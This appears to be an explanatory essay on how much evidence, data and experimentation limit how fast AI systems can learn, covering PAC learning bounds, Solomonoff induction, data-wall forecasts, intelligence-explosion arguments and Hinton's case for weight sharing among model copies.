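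The forecast depends on whether progress in continual learning is easy to measure. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that turning a vague goal into something a machine can score is most of the work. Patel suggested measuring how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. That tests quick learning but not retention, which could easily be tested by having the system learn a hundred games in turn and then play the first one again. A computer could run such a test thousands of times. Scoring whether an editor has learned what a podcast's audience likes would be much harder, because the results take months and nobody can replay those months with a different editor.

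## How much evidence does any learner need?

Even a machine that never forgot what it learned would need evidence to learn from. If a podcast gains listeners in a month when it has both faster editing and a better guest, nobody can tell from that month alone which one helped. Mathematicians have worked out how much evidence some kinds of learning require, and their results apply to both brains and computers.

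The simplest limit follows from the definition of a bit. On average, a yes-or-no answer can rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so even the best doctor can't expect to identify the right one of 1,024 equally likely diagnoses in fewer than ten questions.

### Learning from random examples

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed the standard mathematical model of learning from examples in 1984. It is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner sees random cases with the right answers, such as patients' measurements and whether each patient later had a stroke. It then has to choose a rule that works on new cases. Three numbers describe the task:

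- ε is the share of new cases that the rule may get wrong.
- δ is the risk the learner accepts of missing that target because its examples were unrepresentative.
- d, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the learner's set of candidate rules is. It is the largest number of cases that those rules can label in every possible way.

For example, suppose each candidate rule predicts a stroke whenever blood pressure exceeds some level. These rules can label one patient either way, but with two patients, none of them predicts a stroke only for the one with lower pressure, so d is 1. If each rule instead predicts a stroke whenever a weighted sum of n measurements exceeds some level, d is n + 1.

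Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, gives the known minimum number of examples, m, for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100:

m ≥ max{ (d − 1)/(32ε), ((1 − ε)/ε) × ln(1/δ) }

So the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

| Measurements in the rule | Allowed error (ε) | Accepted risk (δ) | Minimum examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 456 |
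| 10 | 1% | 0.01% | 912 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 3,125 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 31,250 |

Raising accuracy takes much more evidence than raising confidence. Here, cutting the error tenfold multiplies the minimum amount of evidence by ten, while cutting the risk of failure a hundredfold at most doubles it.

The part of the formula that contains δ comes from rare cases. Suppose one patient in 100 has a certain condition, and two candidate rules disagree only about those patients. The chance that m patients include none of them is 0.99^m, which stays above 1 percent until m reaches 459. A learner that has never met such a patient can't tell which rule is right, however long it thinks. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) notes that this part of the minimum holds even for a learner whose examples are quantum states.

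The part that contains d comes from having many rare cases. Suppose 96 percent of patients are alike and the other 4 percent fall evenly into 1,000 kinds, where knowing the right answer for one kind doesn't help with any other. A learner that has seen half of these kinds, and guesses correctly half the time on the rest, is wrong about 1 percent of all patients. Seeing half of the kinds takes about 17,000 patients, so the table's 3,125 is a cautious minimum.

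Hanneke also proved that a suitable algorithm needs no more than a constant multiple of the minimum number of examples. It trains many rules on overlapping parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Learning takes more examples if the answers contain errors or no candidate rule is perfect. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) gives a requirement that grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so coming ten times closer to the best available rule takes a hundred times as many examples.

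These figures assume the worst case, with the hardest rule and the hardest mix of cases, and real problems are often easier. A learner also needs fewer examples if it knows more at the start. If it already knew which ten of the 1,000 measurements mattered, its minimum would fall from 3,125 examples to 456.

Choosing the examples can help even more. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at one of 100 possible doses. A learner that can test any dose can start in the middle and halve the range each time, so it needs at most seven tests. One that has to wait for random cases may need hundreds. A faster mind could get by with much less evidence if it could choose its own experiments.

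### The shortest program

In the 1960s the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that considers every pattern a computer could produce. It treats its observations as a string of bits and tries to predict the next one. Each possible program starts with a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The learner discards programs whose output contradicts its observations and predicts the next bit by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

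A short argument shows why this works when the data contain no randomness. Suppose the shortest program that generates the data is K bits long. Its weight is 2^−K, and the learner never discards it because its predictions are always right. The weights of all the programs add up to at most 1 at the start. Each time the vote is wrong, the programs that predicted wrongly hold at least half of the remaining weight, and the learner discards them. After more than K mistakes, the total weight would be less than 2^−K, which is impossible because the correct program alone weighs that much. So the learner makes at most K mistakes, even if the data go on forever.

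For data with some randomness, Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give Solomonoff's more general result:

S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

Here μ is the process that generates the data, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The error of a prediction is the gap between the learner's probability for the next bit and the true one. S₁ is the expected squared error of the first prediction, S₂ of the second, and so on. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, these expected squared errors add up to at most 347. The learner would then be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 35,000 predictions on average, out of infinitely many.

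Even this learner can't predict what is truly random. Vitányi and Li describe a sequence that alternates the digits of pi with random digits. The learner becomes almost certain of the digits of pi, but it can only learn that each random digit is equally likely to be any of the ten.

Under this result, the evidence a learner needs depends on how complex the pattern is, not on how much data the world contains. The result limits the total error but doesn't determine when the errors happen. For example, a program that prints a million zeros and then switches to ones is only slightly longer than a program that prints zeros forever, and no learner can tell their outputs apart before the switch.

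Nobody can build this learner, because no general method can find the shortest program for a given set of data. Genewein and colleagues note that algorithms can approximate it, but brute-force versions need rapidly growing computation for steady gains in intelligence. They also point out that this learner uses data most efficiently on average across all computable worlds, with simpler worlds given more weight, so a more specialised learner may do better in a particular world.

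### Every possible world

Solomonoff's learner assumes that simple patterns are more likely, but that assumption could fail in some possible world. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, published in the 1990s, describe what happens if a learner has to cope with all possible worlds equally.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with an example in which someone guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three mornings, there are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. Someone who always guesses "tasty" makes no errors in one of the sequences, one error in three of them, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. The average error rate is (0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1)/8, or one half. All 128 possible methods of guessing have the same average,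 including one that predicts the opposite of whatever happened before.

The average comes out this way because all eight histories count as equally likely. Under that assumption, even after two tasty bowls, the third is as likely to be bad as tasty, so the earlier bowls carry no information about the next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

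Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that a learner does well only to the extent that its assumptions suit the problems it faces. Someone who defends a particular method must therefore show that the world has structure the method can use, not just that it has some structure. Wolpert does not claim that all worlds are equally likely.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) offer evidence that neural networks meet this condition. Fewer than one in 500,000 random files can be shortened by 20 bits or more, but networks can greatly compress the answers in many real datasets. The researchers also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images. Networks designed for photographs still learned rules from these images that carried over to new cases. Language models favoured simple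 sequences even before training.

People chose to collect those datasets, probably because they expected to find patterns in them, so the data may make the world look more orderly than it is. But the results suggest that one kind of learner can succeed at many unrelated tasks. The theorems show that every learner, including a brain, needs assumptions. They don't rule out a machine that learns better than people do in the actual world.

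### Enough data, too much computation

A learner can have all the evidence it needs and still fail to find the pattern. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 yes-or-no facts about each patient, and a patient falls ill if an odd number of certain facts are yeses, but nobody knows which facts matter. With perfect records, a computer could identify them by ordinary algebra from a little over 1,000 patients. If a tenth of the outcomes are recorded wrongly, the records of a few thousand patients still contain enough information to identify them, but no known method could do so in any practical amount of time.

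The difficulty is that a learner can't tell when a guess is nearly correct. A rule that includes all but one of the relevant facts predicts no better than a coin toss, so the learner can't improve it step by step, the way neural networks improve in training.

Cryptographers rely on some problems of this kind being hard, though nobody has proved that they are. A related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, holds that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of this hypothesis that AI systems produced in 2026. Some problems that now look hopeless may therefore turn out to be easier.

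In *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, Özkural (2015) estimates how far blind search could get. Each extra bit in a pattern's shortest description doubles the number of programs to try. By one estimate, the whole universe has performed at most 10^120 operations. That is only enough to guarantee finding patterns of up to about 400 bits, the length of a 50-character sentence in ordinary computer text.

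People have discovered far more complicated things because they build on what they know. If a 400-bit pattern can be learned in ten steps of 40 bits each, the search takes about 10^13 attempts instead of 10^120. This works only if the learner can recognise each step as progress, which the learner in the hospital example can't do. Learning in steps also explains why a good teacher or textbook can save a person or a machine so much time.

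### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about how much a mind with almost unlimited computing power could learn from very little data. In the story, a world of unusually intelligent people notices that the stars are flickering in a code. They receive about four million bits, then have ten years to study them before the next batch arrives. They work out that the bits are pictures of a space with more dimensions than ours, and by the third picture they have a good theory of its physics.

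Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. The theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps less likely than Newton's. He accepts that a finite amount of data can reveal only so much, but argues that human scientists come nowhere near that limit.

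A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023, taking the claim to be that a superintelligence would rate Newton's theory as very likely after three frames, and Einstein's as fairly likely after even less. Titotal grants that a few frames could reveal a lot, including that the world contains objects, that space has three dimensions and that the apple is speeding up. But later frames mostly repeat what the earlier ones showed. Better equipment doesn't necessarily help, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records almost nothing useful.

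The frames also fit many other explanations. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's theory requires an unseen object about 10^25 times heavier than the apple. Two apples falling side by side would seem to count against it, because they don't visibly attract each other. If each weighed 100 grams and they were half a metre apart, their gravity would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, much less than a breeze would. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in the 1790s by using heavy lead balls and shielding the apparatus from draughts.

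Telling Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's is harder still. Astronomers distinguished them using a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds per century, and the bending of starlight near the Sun. Titotal ends by revealing that the reply's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer-generated, using software that contained neither theory.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different things. Solomonoff's ideal learner considers every computable theory before it sees any data, so general relativity would be on its list from the start. The harder question is what reason the frames give to prefer it. Probability theory answers that with a simple formula:

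odds after the frames = odds before × (probability of the frames under Einstein's theory / probability under Newton's)

For an apple near the ground, the two theories' predictions differ by about one part in a billion at most, far too little for a webcam to detect. The fraction is therefore almost exactly 1, and the odds hardly change. A learner that initially preferred Newton's theory for its simplicity, or Einstein's for its elegance, would keep that preference.

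This follows from a rule Yudkowsky also states, that a bit carries no information about anything unrelated to it. Someone defending the stronger claim could reply that the pictures contain other clues. A learner could infer something about light from shadows and reflections, and studying light helped lead Einstein to relativity. An ideal learner could also consider which laws of physics allow apples and cameras to exist. Such clues might shift the odds a little, but a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, and using the clues could require simulating whole universes.

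Titotal has the stronger argument on the narrow question, because nothing in three frames could single out general relativity. Yudkowsky's broader point still holds, since a mind can think of the right theory long before it can confirm it, and then it knows which experiment to run. Titotal also agrees that no real AI would have to work from so little. It would start with what people have already written about physics, although researchers could test how much such a system discovers for itself by training models only on old texts.

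### Are people close to the best possible?

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in March 2026 that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He means that intelligence is how efficiently a mind turns experience into skill, and that this efficiency has a maximum. He compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further work eventually makes little difference. He thinks intelligent people have not quite reached the maximum. He also expects machines to be faster and have better memories, but says people can get much of the same benefit from computers and other tools.

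Solomonoff's result supports the idea that an optimum exists, at least on average and for a given way of measuring simplicity, but it doesn't show that people are anywhere near that optimum. Yudkowsky makes this point by comparison with a supernova, whose power is also limited but still far too great for a flameproof suit to protect anyone.

People are probably close to the limit in some tasks. If an election is decided by events that nobody could have foreseen, extra intelligence won't help much in forecasting it. But in mathematics, people have left a great deal undiscovered even though they had all the evidence they needed. In 2026 an AI model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for 87 years. The counterexample is easy to check, and finding it required no experiment.

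Chollet could say that the machine won through speed and memory, not by learning more efficiently from its data, but the two are hard to separate. Solomonoff's learner gets the most out of its data only with unlimited computation, and a mind that can test more explanations against the same evidence will often learn more from it. Chollet's optimum may be real, but a human brain with a few decades to think is unlikely to have come close to it in every field.

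### What a child hears

Current language models use evidence much less efficiently than children do, at least when the evidence is words. The organisers of the annual BabyLM contest estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens come to roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the model. Llama 3 learned far more facts than any 13-year-old knows, as well as several languages and how to program. By LeCun's estimate, a four-year-old has also taken in about 17 times as much data through the eyes as Llama 3's training text contains. Children can also point at things, ask questions and see what happens when they make a mistake. But children who are born blind learn to speak fluently too, so sight can't account for the whole difference.

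The BabyLM challenge tests how much of the gap comes from the way developers train models. Entrants in its main track may use only 100 million words of text, and the organisers test the models' grammar and understanding. In the first round, the best entries outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. In 2024 the organisers found that models generally scored better when entrants used more computation for training, even with limited text. The best entries also changed the training text, training objective and network design. However, these models have far less knowledge of the world than Llama 3, and many went over the same text repeatedly, which a child can't do with speech.

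Children can learn a language from 100 million words, given a human brain and everything else they experience. Learning therefore doesn't always require the much larger amount of text that models use, and better methods could reduce how much models need. If a model needed only a hundredth as much text for the same result, the limited stock of human writing would go a hundred times further, and developers could train models on subjects where slow experiments produce little new data each year.

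## How fast can the world supply and confirm new knowledge?

Even a learner that used evidence as well as possible would still need a source of evidence. Language models learn mostly from text that people have already written, and developers have been enlarging their training sets much faster than people write. Researchers use the term "data wall" for the point at which the supply of useful training data stops keeping pace with the growth of models. Beyond that point, a model can still learn more from the same text, but a person or a machine has to discover whatever is not yet known.

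### The stock of text

Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, estimated that data on the internet was growing by about 7 percent a year, while AI training sets were tripling (Semafor, *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, 2024).

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (June 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, with a likely range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the central estimate. If training sets kept tripling every year, a model would need the whole stock less than three years later. If the stock also grew by 7 percent a year, that would happen only about two months later.

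Epoch AI forecasts that developers will probably use up the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, depending on how they build their models. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, so developers often use more text per parameter than they would if only the cost of training mattered. If they used five times as much, they would run out by 2027. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used ten times as much.

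Forecasts of when AI developers will run out of text have changed before. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026, when the stock was estimated at about 10 trillion tokens. Later research showed that carefully filtered web pages can teach models at least as well as books and papers, which multiplied the estimate by about five. Models can also train on the same text several times without much harm, and this finding multiplied the estimate by another two to five.

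Returns to extra text also diminish. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of many training runs. It is known as the Chinchilla formula, after one of their models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training text, because nobody can predict exactly what people will write. The last term is the error due to limited text. With β at 0.28, halving that term takes about 12 times as much data (2^(1/0.28)), and halving it again takes about 140 times the original amount.

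Training on the full 300 trillion tokens instead of Llama 3's 15 trillion would therefore cut this part of the error by a factor of 2.3. Halving it again would take about 3,600 trillion tokens in total, more than three times the top of Epoch AI's range. A small fall in average error can still matter a lot if it comes from better predictions of the few words that require reasoning, such as the answer to a sum.

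In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives another reason for diminishing returns, which is that texts overlap. A physics student who reaches the edge of the field after 20 textbooks would not gain a superhuman understanding from another 180 that mostly repeat the same material. Lee therefore suspected that AI would level off near human performance on many tasks, even if models could learn from much less text.

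### Making more material

Developers now produce a good deal of training material themselves, in part by having language models rewrite existing documents. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested how much this can help when the original text runs out. A model with 3 billion parameters got worse if it trained more than three times on the same 5 billion tokens of web pages. The researchers then trained a model of the same size on those pages and had it rewrite them as tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations, or questions and answers. A new model trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites did better than any model trained only on the originals. The same was true at every smaller size they tried.

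This process added no new information about the world. The rewrites presumably helped by presenting the same content in more ways, much as rewriting each biography 40 times did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. So a model can learn more from a stock of text than its token count suggests, but rewriting a page about a drug won't reveal a side effect that nobody has noticed. Models can also deteriorate if developers repeatedly train them on their own unselected output, as Genewein and colleagues note.

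Selection is easier when a computer can check whether an answer is right. A model can write thousands of mathematical problems and solutions, and developers can keep the ones that pass. They can also use this kind of check in reinforcement learning to decide which attempts to reward. The program AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours by playing against itself.

Developers now build simulated workplaces, called environments, so that models can practise other tasks in a similar way. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over a billion dollars on them in a year. Building good environments takes scarce expertise. Peter McIntyre, whose company makes them, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that one project needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and that the supply of good ones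 is limited.

These methods helped to keep progress going as high-quality text became scarcer. They have eased the shortage of data most in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

### Would a shortage of data stop rapid progress?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI improves AI faster and faster. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a data shortage would slow this process but not stop it. Forethought divides the future into three phases.

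During the scaling phase, developers keep enlarging and training models until AI matches people at AI research. Forethought thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay this phase. Code is plentiful, but there are few records of how good researchers decide what to try.

In the software intelligence explosion that might follow, AI would improve its own software inside a data centre without needing many more chips. Better software gets the same ability from less computation and less data, so this phase wouldn't depend on an ever larger stock of text. But AI would lose some of the help it now gets from people. Current models learn today's methods partly from the millions of tutorials and programs people have written about them, and people wouldn't yet have written any about a method that AI had just invented. Developers also pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, but once AI surpassed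 the experts, it would have to produce better demonstrations itself.

Forethought expects these problems to slow every step by a similar proportion. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and another month to reach superintelligence. If both steps take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half, so progress still speeds up.

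That conclusion depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If the second step took six times as long, it would also last six months, and the acceleration would be gone. Forethought expects a constant handicap because human material is missing from both steps alike. But other difficulties could grow. Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to measure general intelligence well above the human level, and AI can't reliably improve if nobody can tell which version is better.

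The last phase is broad deployment, in which AI learns thousands of particular jobs. Forethought expects that by then AI will have a learning method about as efficient as a person's. AlphaZero used one learning method to master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly, so a method developed on digital tasks could well work elsewhere. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience in each job to learn from. Some companies would refuse to share such recordings with a potential competitor, but Forethought guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

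Those 300 years would contain no episode longer than four months, though. Recordings of 1,000 architects would show a huge number of drawings and meetings, but they wouldn't follow any building from the first sketch to its tenth year of use. Transformer reports a related objection from Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy group GovAI. Some of the data that AI would need doesn't exist because nobody has run the necessary studies. Reed thinks such delays would add up to several years.

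### Learning by trying

The essay *Limits to Learning* argues that data limit intelligence whatever a mind is made of. AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience at Go within days, but it could play unlimited games against itself, and the real world doesn't offer unlimited practice. On this view, people seem intelligent largely because they copy solutions that earlier generations found by trial and error. Generations of Romans did arithmetic with clumsy numerals without inventing the ones we use, and Arctic explorers starved in places where the Inuit knew how to live.

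The essay gives the reader a choice between having every research paper of the next fifty years now and having an IQ of 200. The papers look more useful, but they would contain fifty years of thinking as well as experiments, so the choice doesn't show whether thinking or experiments are scarcer.

Lee makes a similar case with Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials for the filament of the light bulb. Lee thinks that people who expect a sudden takeover by superintelligence neglect this kind of work. Nick Bostrom replied in an interview with Lee that a more intelligent designer could choose designs that need less testing. Some structures depend on exact measurements, while others fit together like Lego bricks even if the designer's figures are slightly wrong.

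Bostrom's reply works well for the 1,600 materials, because someone who knew enough about melting points and electrical resistance could rule out most of them without testing them. It works less well for the final test. If a bulb has to last 1,000 hours, confirming that it does takes about 42 days, however good the reasoning behind its design.

### Where a computer can check the answer

Mathematicians also learn by trial and error, but a computer can run the trials. For example, OpenAI's September 2026 proof settled whether a fluid flow that starts smoothly can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, a question that had been open for about 90 years.

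OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how groups of AI agents worked on the problem, some trying to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth and others trying to prove the opposite. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI gave that result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved more agents onto the problem. Eighty-eight hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 found a proof that the flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

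If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, their work would have equaled about 100 years of nonstop work by one agent. Running them in parallel fitted most of that into less than four days. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* mentions a dispute over credit, but it doesn't affect the proof.

The result counts against Lee's prediction of a plateau near the edge of human knowledge, at least in mathematics. It fits Lee's broader argument better. Lee thought computers had surpassed people at chess because its rules are simple and fully known. The rules for a valid proof are also simple and fully known.

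The proof also shows a limit of mathematics, because it establishes a result about the equations rather than about water. No real fluid can reach infinite speed, so the equations no longer describe the fluid correctly near a breakdown. Finding out what the fluid does instead may take an experiment.

*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* explains the contrast by what the text contains. A proof is text, and a computer can check all of it. A scientific paper only reports what happened in a laboratory and usually leaves out the failed attempts, which a learner could also use.

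Genewein and colleagues call the need to test ideas against the physical world the "Embodied Bottleneck". Chemical reactions run at their own rates, and heavy objects take time to move. Living things and weather are too complex to simulate precisely over long periods. Weather forecasters can use old records to test a new method on thousands of past days without waiting for new ones. But fifty years of records contain only fifty winters, which isn't many for predicting unusual ones.

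### A new kind of wheat

Suppose a team wants a wheat variety that survives drought. The durations below are illustrative, but each represents a real kind of work.

| Step | People (months) | Fast AI (months) | Fast AI, two growing seasons a year (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study and choose genes to edit | 12 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Edit plants and grow three generations | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Test in the field for three seasons | 36 | 36 | 18 |
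| Analyse the results | 6 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Total | 66 | about 48 | about 30 |

Making the thinking almost instant saves only 18 of the 66 months, as Amdahl's law would predict. Using fields in both the northern and southern hemispheres saves another 18 months, though a variety that suits one place may fail in the other.

These totals assume that the first attempt succeeds. If people needed three consecutive rounds of design and testing, they would take 198 months, or 16.5 years. An AI that needed only one round would finish in 30 months, more than six times as fast, mostly because it would avoid the failed rounds.

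The AI could reduce the number of rounds of testing without being right every time. Suppose each design has a 10 percent chance of working, independently of the others. A team that tests one design per round needs ten rounds on average to find one that works. If it tests 30 designs at once, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent, but that round needs 30 times as many plots and enough land for them.

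### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy, which they divide into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers everything that people or machines can do virtually, such as writing software. The physical sector covers work that requires a body or a machine in a particular place, such as surgery and classroom teaching. A meal, for instance, needs a recipe from the intelligence sector and a cook from the physical sector.

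The model combines the two sectors' outputs as follows:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, P is physical output and I is intelligence output. The weight τ, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the physical sector matters. The parameter ρ determines how easily one kind of output can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is below 1, the two are complements, so each is of limited use without the other, and if it is above 1, they are substitutes.

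Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6, so ρ is −2/3. Because ρ is negative, I^ρ shrinks towards zero as I grows, and total output approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ) × P. They call this intelligence saturation. The table shows what happens if P stays at 1 and τ is 0.5, a value chosen here for simplicity.

| Intelligence output | Total output, elasticity 0.6 | Total output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
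| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 266 |
| No limit | 2.8 | No limit |

If intelligence and physical output are complements, the first tenfold increase in intelligence roughly doubles total output, and all later increases together add only about a third. Doubling physical output would double this ceiling on total output. If the two are substitutes, total output has no ceiling.

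The result therefore depends on the elasticity, and nobody has measured it for these two sectors. Kording and Marinescu took their value of 0.6 from studies of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machines. They also cite evidence that extra intelligence has had modest effects so far. In Denmark, for example, workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time, but those chatbots were much weaker than the agents of late 2026.

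The ceiling also rises with physical output, but the economy's physical capacity grows slowly by the standards of AI. The stock of equipment and buildings that American businesses use grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, and the price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 over thirty years. If AI helped people build laboratories and robots faster, the ceiling would rise faster too.

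In learning, the supply of experiments corresponds to physical output. Mathematics needs hardly any experiments beyond running computers, so this ceiling barely applies to it. In the wheat example, thought and field trials are complements. Kording and Marinescu note that technology can also turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which makes it easier to substitute one for the other. Replacing a laboratory test with a simulation is an example.

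### How much does AI speed up AI research?

AI research can produce and confirm new knowledge faster than farming research, but more slowly than mathematics. Researchers can run most of their experiments on computers, but large training runs take weeks and require many chips. AI already does much of the work in this field, which therefore offers early evidence of how much AI speeds up research.

Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in November 2026 partly because METR found that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly due to AI. We can infer little from this about research whose results take years to judge. A wheat breeder, for example, would probably gain less from the same AI for now.

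Forethought roughly estimates how much AI progress would speed up once AI could do as much research alone as people could. It assumes that people and AI together would then supply ten times as much mental work as people alone. If progress depends equally on mental work and computing power, software would improve about three times (10^0.5) as fast. Better software is only one source of progress in AI, so the overall pace would roughly double.

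A doubling would be a large effect, but much smaller than the tenfold increase in mental work behind it. In Forethought's calculation, the researchers would get this increase without any more computing power for their experiments.

### Shortening the wait

Simulation can save the most time where people already know the rules. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to calculate how air flows over a wing, so they can try thousands of shapes before they build one. Nobody has comparable equations for how a whole mouse works. Transformer describes the difficulty as a catch-22, because AI needs data from messy real situations to simulate them well, but the simulation was meant to avoid collecting so much data.

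Testing in the real world can be slow. Self-driving cars took decades to reach the roads, even though their developers made heavy use of simulated practice, because each real test had to be safe. But a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so some of that delay came from inefficient learning, and a better learner might avoid that part.

Running many experiments at once helps if none has to wait for another's result, but it can't replace the passage of time within a single experiment. A trial could give a drug to 1,000 patients for 40 months or to 40,000 patients for one month. Both provide 40,000 patient-months of data, but the shorter trial can't reveal harm that first appears in the second year.

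Researchers can sometimes find an earlier sign of the result they are waiting for. An engineer can run a light bulb hotter than normal so that it fails sooner, then calculate how long it would have lasted in ordinary use. A doctor can measure a drug's effect on blood pressure instead of counting strokes. But researchers first have to show that the early sign predicts the later result, which usually takes at least one long study.

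Ageing is among the hardest cases. Transformer suggests that even a very capable AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow it. Part of that wait may already be over, because millions of people have taken common medicines for decades and some of their health records survive. An AI could search those records for people who aged unusually slowly, though it would have to separate the effect of a medicine from the reasons people were taking it. It could not do this for medicines that nobody has taken yet.

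## Can artificial minds pool what they learn?

Running many experiments at once helps most if everyone can use all the results. People share results by talking and writing, so no member of a hundred-person laboratory knows everything the other 99 have learned. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thinks digital minds can share what they learn far more completely.

### Hinton's argument

Hinton notes in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital computers follow their programs exactly. Engineers can therefore run the same network on thousands of machines, and each weight does the same job in every copy. Each copy can study different data and work out how its weights should change in response. The copies then average these changes and all adopt the result, so every copy learns from data that only one of them has read.

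Brains can't share weights, because each is wired differently and learns to use the quirks of its own cells. A chemist has to explain things to a student, who tries to imitate the explanations, and Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process". A summary of one of his talks on the website Stellar Moments gives his example of a thousand students who each take a different university course. If they could share weights as they went along, each would finish knowing all thousand courses.

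The same summary puts the content of a sentence at roughly 100 bits, which agrees with the estimate of one bit per character for a 100-character sentence. In an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their changes. That equals ten billion sentences, which would take a person speaking at 39 bits per second about 800 years to say.

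### What is in an update?

The message is a trillion bits long, but it contains much less knowledge than that. Developers often send the change to each weight as a 32-bit number. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes training runs that cut this to 8 or even 4 bits. Copies can also train separately for up to 500 steps before they combine their changes, with only a small loss in performance.

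The size of an update can greatly overstate how much new information it contains. All the copies start a step with the same weights, so any of them could work out another's update by studying the same text. The update therefore can't contain more new information than the text does. Suppose a copy has just read four million tokens, or about 16 million characters. At one bit per character, the text contains 16 million bits of information. An update to a trillion weights, at 32 bits each, is two million times as large.

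The copies could therefore share the same information by sending one another the text, but sending the update saves them the work of studying it, which a person given a textbook still has to do. A thousand copies can each do a thousandth of the studying and all learn the whole course. Hinton is right that people have no equivalent. His estimates of the advantage range from "millions of times" in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* to billions in the Stellar Moments summary, but they don't measure how much more knowledge the copies gain.

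### Why a thousand copies don't learn a thousand times faster

When a thousand copies each read one text and average their changes after every step, the result is the same as if one copy had read all thousand texts before changing its weights. Extra copies therefore enlarge the batch, which is the set of examples read in one step, and their value depends on how much a larger batch helps.

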